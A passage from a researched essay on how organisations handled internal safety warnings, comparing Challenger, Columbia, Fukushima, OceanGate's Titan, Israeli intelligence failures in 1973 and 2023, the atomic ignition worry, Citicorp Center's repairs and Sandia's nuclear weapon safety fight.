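If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with trouble would be about 1 in 300. One of the twenty warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them, but this barely affects the result. Leaving out the undamaged flights resembles what inquiries do when they study only disasters. Tufte believes that if the engineers had drawn the right chart, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

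Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, quote this charge and reject it. They say the engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two flights, those at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for temperature data in September 1985 and never received it. They also say Tufte plotted the wrong things. His chart combines all kinds of damage into one score, although the engineers feared one kind in particular, gas blowing past a ring that hasn't sealed in time, and it mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures.

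The point about missing data is a good defence of the engineers, though Boisjoly was defending his own conduct. It hardly excuses Thiokol and NASA, which had a year after the cold flight to look up the weather on 24 launch days. The complaint about mixed temperatures seems weaker, since the commission's table lists a joint temperature for every flight.

A chart showing only the kind of damage the engineers feared, gas blowing past a ring, would have been less persuasive than Tufte's. In the commission's table, this happened in the joints between segments on just two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. The chart would have had two points, and one of them was the warm flight that NASA kept bringing up. The engineers knew that the cold flight had leaked far more, but two points are too few to show a trend. Whether Tufte's chart would have been persuasive enough is a guess, because no shuttle had flown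 within 20 degrees of the temperature expected the next morning.

Of the three explanations, Vaughan's best accounts for the years before the launch, when there was no open confrontation. It doesn't explain why Thiokol recommended against launching at nine o'clock and in favor of it at eleven. I think NASA's reaction and the switched burden of proof better explain that reversal. A better chart might have helped Lund hold his position, though this is a more modest claim than Tufte's.

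### Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Just over a minute later, a chunk of insulating foam tore away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the NASA (2013) case study, nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the official report, says the shuttle's designers considered falling foam dangerous because parts of the heat shield are so fragile that a thumbnail leaves a mark. But shuttles kept coming home after losing foam, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. Another chapter, *History As Cause* (2003), reports that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. That chapter describes the same normalisation of deviance as before Challenger, but it isn't independent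 support for Vaughan's theory, because NASA's history notes that Vaughan largely wrote it.

The launch film didn't show exactly where the foam had hit or what it had done. Military satellites and telescopes might have, and people inside the programme asked for such pictures three times:

- The day after launch, the head of the group that reviews launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. Hale had a top secret clearance and knew how to request military images, Spaceflight Now notes, and agreed to look into it.
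- On 21 January a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance phoned a shuttle manager in Houston.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, who co-led the engineers assessing the damage, e-mailed a manager in NASA's engineering department and asked whether they could "beg" for outside help.

Hale phoned the Defense Department on 22 January, and it began to look for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the work stopped. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, she had asked other managers whether anyone had an official requirement for pictures and found nobody who did. She hadn't asked the engineers assessing the damage. Rocha's request had gone through his own department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took it as the engineers' preference rather than a mission requirement.

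The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, and this time the managers who demanded proof were also withholding the evidence. They wouldn't get pictures until the engineers showed that the damage threatened the shuttle, which the engineers couldn't do without pictures. The engineers instead used a computer model that NASA had tested on debris hundreds of times smaller than the chunk that hit Columbia. Their results were full of uncertainties, but a manager left most of these out when summarising the results for Ham's team on 24 January as showing no danger to the flight.

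In a draft e-mail, Rocha called the decision not to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible". He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass his superiors. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up.

Ham had told her team on 21 January that the foam wasn't really a factor for this flight because there wasn't much anyone could do about it. Someone who is sure that nothing can be done has no reason to seek better information, even if they believe the warning. But NASA hadn't seriously looked for a rescue plan. According to Furniss, Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress during the investigation that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The board later judged that sending the shuttle Atlantis to fetch the crew would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered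 the damage in the first week.

Suppose Ham thought there was a 1% chance that the damage was fatal and a 50% chance that a rescue would work. Taking pictures would then have had a 1 in 200 chance of saving seven people, and would have taken some hours of mission time. The evidence needed to justify taking pictures can be much weaker than the evidence needed to justify a rescue, but NASA's managers seem to have asked for the stronger evidence before they would allow pictures.

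The schedule mattered here too, although less directly. NASA was working towards a February 2004 deadline for a major part of the International Space Station. While Columbia was in orbit, Ham wrote in an e-mail that NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier loss of foam had been "lousy". She was considering whether those reasons would hold up for the next launch.

### Where the warnings stopped

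Several of these classifications are debatable, particularly where a decision-maker never had to say what they believed.

| Warning | What happened to it | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall's memo on the joint, 1979 | NASA kept the design | Credibility |
| Analysis of the cold flight, February 1985 | The summary for headquarters left out temperature | Channel |
| Boisjoly's memo, July 1985 | Lund agreed and set up a team, but it lacked support and flights continued | Priority |
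| Headquarters briefing, August 1985 | NASA flew on instead of waiting for a new design | Priority, perhaps credibility |
| Launch constraint, from July 1985 | Mulloy waived it and senior managers didn't know | Channel |
| Thiokol's first recommendation | Hardy and Mulloy thought the second ring would hold | Credibility |
| Engineers' objections during the break | Managers shared some of the concern but changed the standard of proof | Priority |
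| The dispute as a whole | Nobody told Aldrich or Moore | Channel |
| Foam loss before Columbia | Managers saw a maintenance problem | Credibility |
| Requests for pictures | Ham stopped them without hearing from the engineers | Channel, perhaps credibility |
| Damage analysis | The summary left out most of the uncertainty | Channel |
| Rocha's e-mail | He didn't send it | Channel |

The cancelled pictures are the hardest case to classify, because Choo gave three reasons for the refusal and we don't know which of them would have been enough alone. Rocha's full message would have made no difference if Ham had heard it and still believed that nothing could be done.

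The failures also caused one another. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that, as far as he could tell, the people at Marshall hadn't passed on the dispute because they didn't think it was significant enough. On his account, the channel failed because people one level below him didn't believe the warning. NASA already required its managers to report critical problems upwards, but this didn't help because Mulloy had to decide whether the problem was critical, and he had just spent the evening arguing that it wasn't. A rule to report every contractor recommendation against launching, even one later withdrawn, would not have depended on his judgment.

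## What happened to warnings at TEPCO, OceanGate and in Israeli intelligence?

A stricter reporting rule might have brought Thiokol's objections to Aldrich, but it would have made no difference at OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in its own submersible. Its head of marine operations raised his objections with the chief executive in person, who fired him. At the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), engineers told a senior executive that a tsunami could flood one of its nuclear plants, and he asked for more research. In Israel, mid-level intelligence officers dismissed warnings of an attack in 1973 and again in 2023. In each case, someone with at least some power to act heard the warning. Much therefore depends on whether they had good reason to doubt it.

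### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

In 2002 a Japanese government body published a long-term assessment of earthquake risks. In 2008 a TEPCO unit used it to calculate that a tsunami could reach as high as 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. That summer the engineers took the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. Muto put off building defences and had the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question first. The study was still unfinished on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of roughly the predicted height flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

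Asking for a study looks more like honest doubt than denial, but earthquake research takes years, and the plant kept running in the meantime with no protection against a wave of that size. Shareholders later sued, arguing that the executives could have taken simpler precautions, such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025).

Suppose Muto gave the government's assessment only a one in ten chance of being right, and thought that if it was right, such a tsunami would come once in 500 years. The chance in any one year would then be 1 in 5,000. A court later put the company's losses at 13.3 trillion yen, or about $90 billion, so each year of waiting had an expected cost of about 2.7 billion yen ($18 million). That might not justify a seawall costing tens of billions of yen, but even with such strong doubts about the assessment, it would easily justify a generator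 on a hill, provided the generator could keep the reactors cool.

Muto couldn't have known the exact cost of a meltdown, and the operators of a nuclear plant can imagine dozens of other hazards with similar odds. But the potential damage may have been far greater than 13.3 trillion yen. Kaido (2022), the shareholders' lawyer, writes in *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit* that the accident could have led to the collapse of the nation.

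Japanese courts spent years deciding whether the executives should have acted. In the criminal case, court-appointed lawyers sought five-year prison sentences for Muto and two colleagues over the deaths of 44 people, most of them patients who had to evacuate from a local hospital. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. In March 2025, after the third defendant had died, the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final, ruling that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, Newsday reports.

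The shareholders' civil case initially had the opposite result. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable and ordered four former executives, including Muto, to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court then upheld the criminal acquittals, and The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* pointed out that this conflicted with the civil ruling. In June 2025 the High Court overturned the civil award. It held that the experts' predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

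The judges who disagreed had the same estimate but differed over how reliable a forecast must be before a company has to act on it. Thiokol and NASA had the same dispute over the burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents. Courts have to rule that a disaster either was or wasn't foreseeable, and a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 will usually sound unforeseeable to them, even when it's a good reason to spend money on precautions.

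The trials are also weak evidence of what the executives believed. In the civil case, the defendants argued that the studies weren't credible. Saying that they had believed the estimate but put off the work because of its cost would have come close to admitting negligence, so they had a strong reason to present any priority failure as a credibility failure.

### OceanGate's hull

OceanGate's submersible, the Titan, had a hull of carbon fibre glued to titanium ends. No independent body had certified the vessel. In January 2018, as the company prepared for its first trip to the Titanic, the director of marine operations, David Lochridge, inspected the Titan and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He wrote that nobody should use it in trials until the company had dealt with them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes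 what happened next.

The day after he submitted the report, Lochridge met for two hours with the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and other managers. He asked for more tests of the hull. Rush, who recorded the meeting, said Lochridge's idea of the correct approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. Four days later OceanGate fired Lochridge by letter, describing the two men as at an impasse.

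Rush gave a reason for not deferring to Lochridge, which Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes from the transcript: "Everybody at Boeing doesn't get to sign off on the aerodynamics." A company can't give every employee a veto over every design, but Lochridge was responsible for the safety of crew and passengers and had long experience with submersibles. He was therefore the kind of messenger whom participants in the deaf effect experiments took most seriously. Later that year Rush told another critic, the expedition leader Rob McCallum, that he had heard such "baseless cries" too often.

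Lochridge then went outside the company. In February 2018 he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that handles retaliation against whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never began the investigation, and in December Lochridge withdrew the complaint because of the emotional toll. The BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* reports that OSHA passed his concerns to the Coast Guard. OSHA did e-mail a Coast Guard officer who no longer handled such cases, but the Coast Guard's forensic examiners concluded that the e-mail never arrived.

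Meanwhile, test dives seemed to prove Lochridge wrong. In June 2018 the hull survived an unmanned descent to 4,000 metres, slightly deeper than the Titanic, and in December Rush took it to almost the same depth alone. OceanGate announced that the December dive had completely validated its engineering. But a hull can survive several dives and still be wearing out, and the Coast Guard found that OceanGate never worked out how many dives a hull could take.

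Stronger evidence came in April 2019, when Rush took three other people on a dive and they heard cracking sounds like gunshots. One of the three, the owner of another submersible, wrote to Rush that the noise suggested a flaw in one part of the hull. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data. The director of engineering, who thought the hull was flexing too much, refused to approve the Titanic expedition, and Rush had to schedule more test dives. Before one of them, a pilot shone a light behind the hull's lining and found a crack about four feet long.

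This was the only warning at OceanGate that stopped a Titanic expedition, and it came from someone whose approval Rush needed. Two months later Rush fired him. The company told customers it had cancelled the trip because of a problem with the support ship.

OceanGate then built a second hull, also of carbon fibre. In July 2022, as the Titan was coming up from the Titanic, passengers heard a loud bang. When a contractor passed on their concerns along with her own, a director told her that she had "a bad attitude" and lacked "an explorer mindset". The company sent her home early. According to the Coast Guard, data from the hull's sensors that year showed serious structural damage, but OceanGate either didn't understand the data or didn't act on it. The next director of engineering left in early 2023 because of the declining safety standards, and Rush didn't fill the post. On 18 June 2023 the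 Titan imploded with Rush at the controls, killing all five people on board.

Lochridge had inspected the first hull, not the one that imploded, so the disaster doesn't directly prove him right. His warning was still credible, because he was asking for tests of an unproven material on which people's lives would depend, and the tests weren't ruinously expensive. When OceanGate finally sent the cracked hull to a pressure chamber in October 2019, five days there cost $60,200. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) values the submersible and its launch system at about $4.2 million.

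Rush probably did believe that the Titan was safe. He told Lochridge that the dive would be "one of the safest things I will ever do", and he repeatedly dived in it himself. This was therefore mainly a credibility failure, although the Coast Guard also blames financial pressure. By 2023 Rush had lent the company $1.85 million within a year, and it was asking employees to go without pay temporarily. His belief may have been sincere but motivated, as in Bénabou's model. The company also had little money to test whether the Titan was safe. When a contractor recommended testing thick samples of the carbon fibre to measure its strength, OceanGate said it would cost too much.

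### Israel in 1973

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov was an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command in 1973. On 1 and 3 October he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel Gedalia, documents that pointed to Egyptian preparations for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Egypt said its troops along the Suez Canal were on an exercise, but Siman-Tov thought the exercise was a cover. Gedalia didn't pass the documents on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and 2,656 Israelis died in the war that followed.

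The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, mainly blamed military intelligence, then the only body in Israel that analysed intelligence for the government. The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* explains that its officers held to an assumption that became known as "the concept": Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had long-range planes that could destroy Israel's air force and Scud missiles that could deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt. Egypt had too few of either, so they expected no war. Someone who reasons this way can accept every report of tanks and bridging equipment and still conclude that it's an exercise, because the argument depends on what Egypt wants rather than what its army is doing.

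For that reason, Siman-Tov's papers probably wouldn't have changed the outcome if Gedalia had passed them on. Headquarters already had plenty of similar evidence. On 5 October it sent out a review that listed many signs of an imminent attack, and five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The government saw only the official estimate, which called war unlikely. By the test used earlier, this was a credibility failure at the top of military intelligence, which caused a channel failure to the political leaders above. In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, Gilboa argues from another warning that day that even the best intelligence "will come to nothing" without an ongoing dialogue between the head of military intelligence and the chief of staff.

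A false alarm in May 1973 had made it easier to disbelieve later warnings. Israel prepared for war when Egypt held a large drill, and the chief of staff lost some credibility. The drill also gave intelligence officers confidence in Israel's secret listening devices, which may have been more dangerous. The devices had correctly shown that Egypt was only holding a drill, so commanders trusted them to give at least 48 hours' notice of a real attack, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph has argued that in October the head of military intelligence left these devices switched off for most of the crisis while the chief of staff believed they were on. If so, the chief of staff was wrongly reassured when the devices gave no warning.

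Even working devices might have misled the Israelis. Two days before the attack, at least 93% of Egyptian officers didn't know that it was coming, according to testimony in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Suppose the Israelis had overheard ten randomly chosen officers all talking as if they were on an exercise. They would certainly have heard this before a real exercise, but they also had a 48% chance of hearing it before a war (0.93¹⁰). The ten conversations should therefore only have halved the odds of war. The Israelis had no way of knowing the 93% figure, so they could understandably have made the mistake of being much more reassured.

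After the war, military intelligence set up a small devil's-advocate unit, nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra* (Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely"). Its staff see the same material as the regular analysts, argue against the prevailing estimate, and can send their papers directly to senior leaders. This should prevent a repeat of 5 October, when the leaders didn't know anyone disagreed. The unit does less to make leaders believe a warning, because they may discount objections from people whose job is to object, as Betts warned in 1978.

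### Israel in 2023

Michigan Public (2025) reports that Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, learned as early as 2018 of a plan by the Palestinian group Hamas to invade from Gaza, but didn't consider it a realistic threat. In 2022 military intelligence obtained a detailed version, which it called Jericho Wall. The 40-page document described a rocket barrage, drones that would disable cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing the border on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider, according to The Conversation. The army dismissed this plan as unrealistic too. Israeli leaders thought that an 11-day conflict in 2021 had weakened Hamas and deterred it from major action, according to JNS.

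In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely followed the plan. The participants used the Quran quotation from the top of the document, The Jerusalem Post reports. A colonel called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote, "in short, let's wait patiently." She replied that it was "a plan designed to start a war", in e-mails that The Independent quotes. Some colleagues agreed with her, and one reminded the others that the 1973 attack had also seemed imaginary.

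Shortly before the attack a sergeant known as V, apparently the same analyst, sent another warning. "The sword is coming", she wrote to the intelligence chief of the division guarding the Gaza border, according to IDA, a US research institute. On 7 October Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. One intelligence report had predicted 200 to 250 hostages, according to Lawfare, and junior officers say they pointed it out to their seniors, who ignored it.

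The officers who read the plan in 2022 had some excuse. Armed groups write many plans that they can't carry out, and a military assessment at the time found that it wasn't yet possible to tell whether Hamas had fully adopted this one. By July 2023, after the exercise, that excuse was much weaker. Suppose the colonel had thought there was a 1% chance that Hamas would try the plan within a year. Suppose also that the chance of Hamas rehearsing the plan in such detail was, say, 60% if it was serious and 5% if it wasn't. The exercise should then have raised his estimate to about 11%. He could still have thought that the analyst was probably wrong, but an 11% chance of an invasion was far too high to just wait.

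The plan never reached the chief of staff, the defence minister or the prime minister, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The channel to them failed, but as at NASA the failure began with disbelief one or more levels below. Some Israelis suspect that the colonel dismissed the warning because it came from a woman. The e-mails don't show whether that was his reason, though soldiers who watched the border, many of them young women, also say their superiors ignored them.

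False alarms don't seem to have played the same part as in 1973. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes findings that Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in the spring of 2022 and again in 2023, and that Israeli intelligence noticed neither occasion. An analyst who raised the alarm in April 2023 would have been right about the danger, but because Hamas didn't attack that month, her colleagues would probably have trusted her less in October.

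The army published a 19-page summary of its investigation in February 2025. The summary acknowledged that military intelligence had misunderstood Hamas's goals, decision-making and plans, according to Saudi Gazette's *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas attack* (2025). The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that several findings repeat those of the Agranat Commission, including underestimating the enemy and missing warning signs. The investigation also found a lack of critical internal review of estimates, even though the army still had the devil's-advocate unit meant to provide it.

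The army and Shin Bet were investigating themselves, which is some reason for caution. But both admitted that they had the plan and hadn't believed it, and they are unlikely to have invented an admission that reflects badly on them.

### Was the disbelief reasonable?

| | What the doubter would have had to accept | What acting would have involved | Was the doubt reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO, 2008 | A disputed forecast of a rare event | A seawall, or cheaper backup power on high ground | Yes, but waiting without any precautions wasn't |
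| OceanGate, 2018 | That the company's central design choice might be wrong | Tests and delay, perhaps a different material | No |
| Israel, October 1973 | That Egypt would fight without the weapons it was thought to need | Calling up reserves, months after a false alarm | Partly, though less so each day |
| Israel, July 2023 | That Hamas was neither deterred nor incapable | More troops on the border and closer surveillance | Hardly, after the exercise |

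The doubters seem to have treated belief as all or nothing. Muto could have bought a generator without accepting the tsunami forecast, and the colonel could have moved some troops or passed the analyst's report to his own superiors without expecting an invasion. NASA's managers made the same mistake when they asked for proof of damage before they would look for any. Leaders who act only on warnings they believe will do nothing about dangers that are less likely than not, and most credible warnings of catastrophe are about such dangers.

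More evidence would probably have helped some of these leaders more than others. At TEPCO, a firmer forecast might have been enough, since Muto had asked for one. At OceanGate, Rush received increasingly strong evidence for five years. When a four-foot crack was found in the hull, he at first wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks. He eventually replaced the hull but used the same material. Both Israeli failures lie somewhere in between, because the officers held a theory about the enemy that could explain almost any troop movement as a drill or a bluff.

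All four judgments may be too harsh on the doubters, because in hindsight it is easy to overlook any tsunami forecasts that utilities shelved without consequence and any sergeants who predicted attacks that never came. This matters least for OceanGate, because Lochridge wanted the company to test its only deep-sea hull before putting people inside it, which would have been good advice even if the hull had turned out to be sound.

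## When have leaders believed an internal warning and acted on it?

The warnings at NASA, TEPCO, OceanGate and in Israeli intelligence all came before disasters. To work out why they failed, we also need to look at warnings that succeeded, as the Rogers Commission needed to look at the shuttle flights whose seals came back undamaged. For example, if Thiokol's engineers lost the argument because they had few numbers, people who won such arguments should usually have had more.

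Successful warnings are harder to find than failed ones, because inquiries follow disasters and the people involved often have reasons to keep quiet. Physicists worried during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but few people knew this before 1959. The owners of a New York skyscraper secretly strengthened it in 1978, and the public learned of it in 1995. Engineers warned in 1974 that a fire could set off American nuclear weapons, and newspapers began covering the dispute in 1990.

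### Could the bomb ignite the air?

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and the explosion is so hot that light nuclei nearby might fuse, releasing more energy. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that nitrogen in the air might fuse this way. If each patch of fusing air heated the next enough to fuse, one bomb could consume the whole atmosphere.

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the bomb's design, took a long train journey to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists, who was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but in an interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe dated it to 1942. Bethe said he never believed in the danger. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and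 Teller soon agreed with him.

Teller later worked through the problem more carefully with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They compared how fast burning air gains energy with how fast it loses it. Hot air radiates energy, and because air is transparent, most of that energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. Wherever the three physicists were unsure of a figure, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that fast enough nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could produce them. The three recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

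Their report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, so it can't have reassured anyone beforehand. Compton may never have been reassured. In Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe recalls that Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying.

In a popular version of the story, Compton set a limit on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood and that ignition was impossible, "not a matter of probabilities." Many of Compton's quotes in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it's unclear how much of the interview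 took place.

The three-in-a-million limit is probably a myth, or at least misremembered. The 1946 calculation compares energy gained with energy lost, which gives a safety margin rather than a probability. The limit would also have been laxer than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

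But Bethe's "impossible" was too strong as well. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. Suppose one careful calculation in a thousand is badly wrong, and that a wrong one leaves a 1% chance of ignition. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. An argument that doesn't rely on the same calculation helps protect against such mistakes, and Bethe had one. In a 1946 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (dated 2020 on its website), he pointed out that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be rarer than those inside stars. Even in the sun, the carbon would take several million years to burn up.

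Teller's warning was a false alarm, but Oppenheimer and Compton were right to have it checked. The check occupied a few physicists while everyone else kept building the bomb. Because the answer was reassuring, neither man had to choose between the bomb and the warning. Compton reportedly said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, but he said this long after the war. We learn more about a leader's priorities when a check finds a danger, as when an AI company halts a release after its own tests.

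### Citicorp's secret repairs

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, stands on columns at the middle of its four sides instead of at its corners. In 1978, soon after construction ended, a student asked the tower's chief structural engineer, William LeMessurier, about the design. According to NIST, the US standards institute, LeMessurier replied that New York's building code required him to consider only winds that hit the sides head-on. But the question prompted him to go back to the wind-tunnel results and check winds that hit a corner and push on two sides at once.

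AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016) describes a Princeton student, Diane Hartley, who obtained the Citicorp tower's plans from a junior engineer at LeMessurier's firm and calculated that corner winds caused much higher stresses. Hartley may not have been the student who prompted LeMessurier, and the commentary *Citicorp Building* still treats that student's identity as unresolved.

LeMessurier had recently learned that the builders had bolted the tower's diagonal braces together instead of welding them. Joe Morgenstern, whose *New Yorker* article *City Perils* broke the story in 1995, calls this a sound choice that hadn't worried LeMessurier at first. But he now calculated that winds hitting the tower's corners raised the load on some braces by 40% and the load on their joints by 160%, according to *Citicorp Center engineering crisis*. The load on the joints rose more because they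 carry only the part of the wind's pull that the building's weight doesn't cancel. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight cancels 75, the bolts have to hold 25. If the pull rises to 140, they have to hold 65, which is 160% more.

In Morgenstern's account, LeMessurier estimated a 1 in 16 chance each year of a storm strong enough to bring down the tower. A 400-ton concrete block near the top, which slides on oil to steady the building, would cut this to 1 in 55, but only if its electricity stayed on during the storm. At those odds, the tower would have a 96% chance of falling within 50 years, or 60% if the block always worked.

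LeMessurier risked lawsuits and his reputation by taking the problem to Citicorp's senior executives, who agreed to repair the tower. Welders reinforced the joints in secret at night, while tenants used the building by day. Hurricane Ella approached the city on 1 September, before the work was finished, and then turned away.

Engineering teachers have for decades used LeMessurier's story as a model of good conduct, but recent research casts doubt on how much danger the tower was in. In *Blown away*, Duthinh recalculated the forces with a modern wind database and found that head-on winds strain the tower more than corner winds do. *Citicorp Building* notes that the original wind-tunnel tests had also indicated this. LeMessurier had those tests, so it's unclear why he concluded otherwise.

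This doesn't prove that the bolts were strong enough, since a joint can also be too weak for head-on winds. According to Engineers Ireland, some of LeMessurier's close collaborators said the building had more defects than the *New Yorker* revealed. The repairs may therefore have been unnecessary, or necessary for reasons other than the famous one. Either way, the executives were right to act, because the tower's own designer was telling them that it might fall on midtown Manhattan, and he had strong personal reasons to hope he was wrong.

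The warning also reached only the people who had to be told, and the tenants and neighbours never learned of the danger they were supposedly in. Engineers Ireland finds it curious that LeMessurier didn't try to change the building code, since by his own reasoning the code left other towers at risk. The designers of those towers didn't get the warning, which was a channel failure.

### Sandia's burned circuit boards

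Sandia National Laboratories designs many of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the switches meant to stop them from going off by accident. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a single switch prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. After another crash, in Greenland in 1968, the Pentagon set a stricter standard that a warhead should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of detonating in an accident.

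Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see whether the existing designs were good enough. They found that a charred circuit board could start conducting electricity, and that melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit. By 1972 they had a remedy that put two switches, called strong links, between the detonators and any source of power. One closes only when someone enters the right code, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. A third part, the weak link, fails early in a fire and disables the weapon. If each strong link has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

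Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and required the new safety system in all new designs. But the military already had thousands of older weapons, and some of Peurifoy's superiors opposed modifying them because it would take money from research and imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. In April 1974, Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, briefed Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing.

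That November they put the warning in writing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces what became known as the Fowler letter. Fowler wrote that designers had expected most of the weapons to stay in storage bunkers, but the military now kept many of them on aircraft ready to take off. None of the aircraft-delivered weapons then in the stockpile fully met the new standard. The letter specified how each safety device could fail and which weapons to modify, replace or retire. Peurifoy's circle recalled an official at the commission replying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Peurifoy said the letter caused an uproar because it had destroyed "plausible deniability". The executives in Chernov and colleagues' work described the same preference for not knowing.

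For the next 15 years Stan Spray, a Sandia engineer, showed burned circuit boards to more than 5,000 people. In March 1979 the Pentagon approved changes to several types of bomb, but it put off a decision on the SRAM, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert, until the Air Force had finished more studies. Muto later similarly put off a decision on the tsunami estimate at TEPCO until more studies were done.

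In September 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear missiles called SRAMs caught fire at an air base in North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. An expert later told a closed Senate hearing that the result might otherwise have been worse than Chernobyl. SRAMs still stayed on alert for a decade after the fire.

Critics of the SRAM missile gained support in 1988, when Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, led a government review that warned of an unacceptable risk of accidents. The following year Peurifoy met with Senator John Glenn for half an hour, and Glenn raised the matter with the energy secretary. Newspaper articles followed in the spring of 1990, and in June the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took the SRAM off alert.

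In December 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to Congress, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, that only 52% of the stockpile had the modern safety system, although it was "relatively simple and inexpensive". They were concerned that officials had known of serious problems for at least a decade without dealing with them. They also wanted officials to have to show that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. Thiokol's managers had dropped that standard of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

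The delay seems to have come partly from disbelief and partly from other priorities. Some officials thought the weapons were safe. Others accepted the case for modifying them, but the factories had limited capacity, and the Pentagon gave new weapons priority over old ones. The committees that reviewed safety did little to help, because the service that used a weapon chaired them and most of their members worked for the military.

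### Why did one warning take 16 years?

| | Who warned | How others could check | What acting required | Time until leaders acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Teller, one of the bomb's designers | Calculation | A few physicists' time | Almost none |
| Citicorp Center | LeMessurier, the tower's engineer | Calculation and wind-tunnel data | Secret repairs and legal risk | Weeks |
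| SRAM missile | Fowler and Peurifoy, senior weapons engineers | Burning the parts | Modifying old weapons, or taking missiles off alert | Nearly 16 years |

Neither expertise nor the quality of the evidence explains the difference. Everyone who gave these warnings was an expert on the subject. A burned circuit board is easier to understand than a calculation about nitrogen nuclei, and at least as convincing. Being specific and easy to test helps a warning, but that doesn't explain the difference either, because Peurifoy's warning was both.

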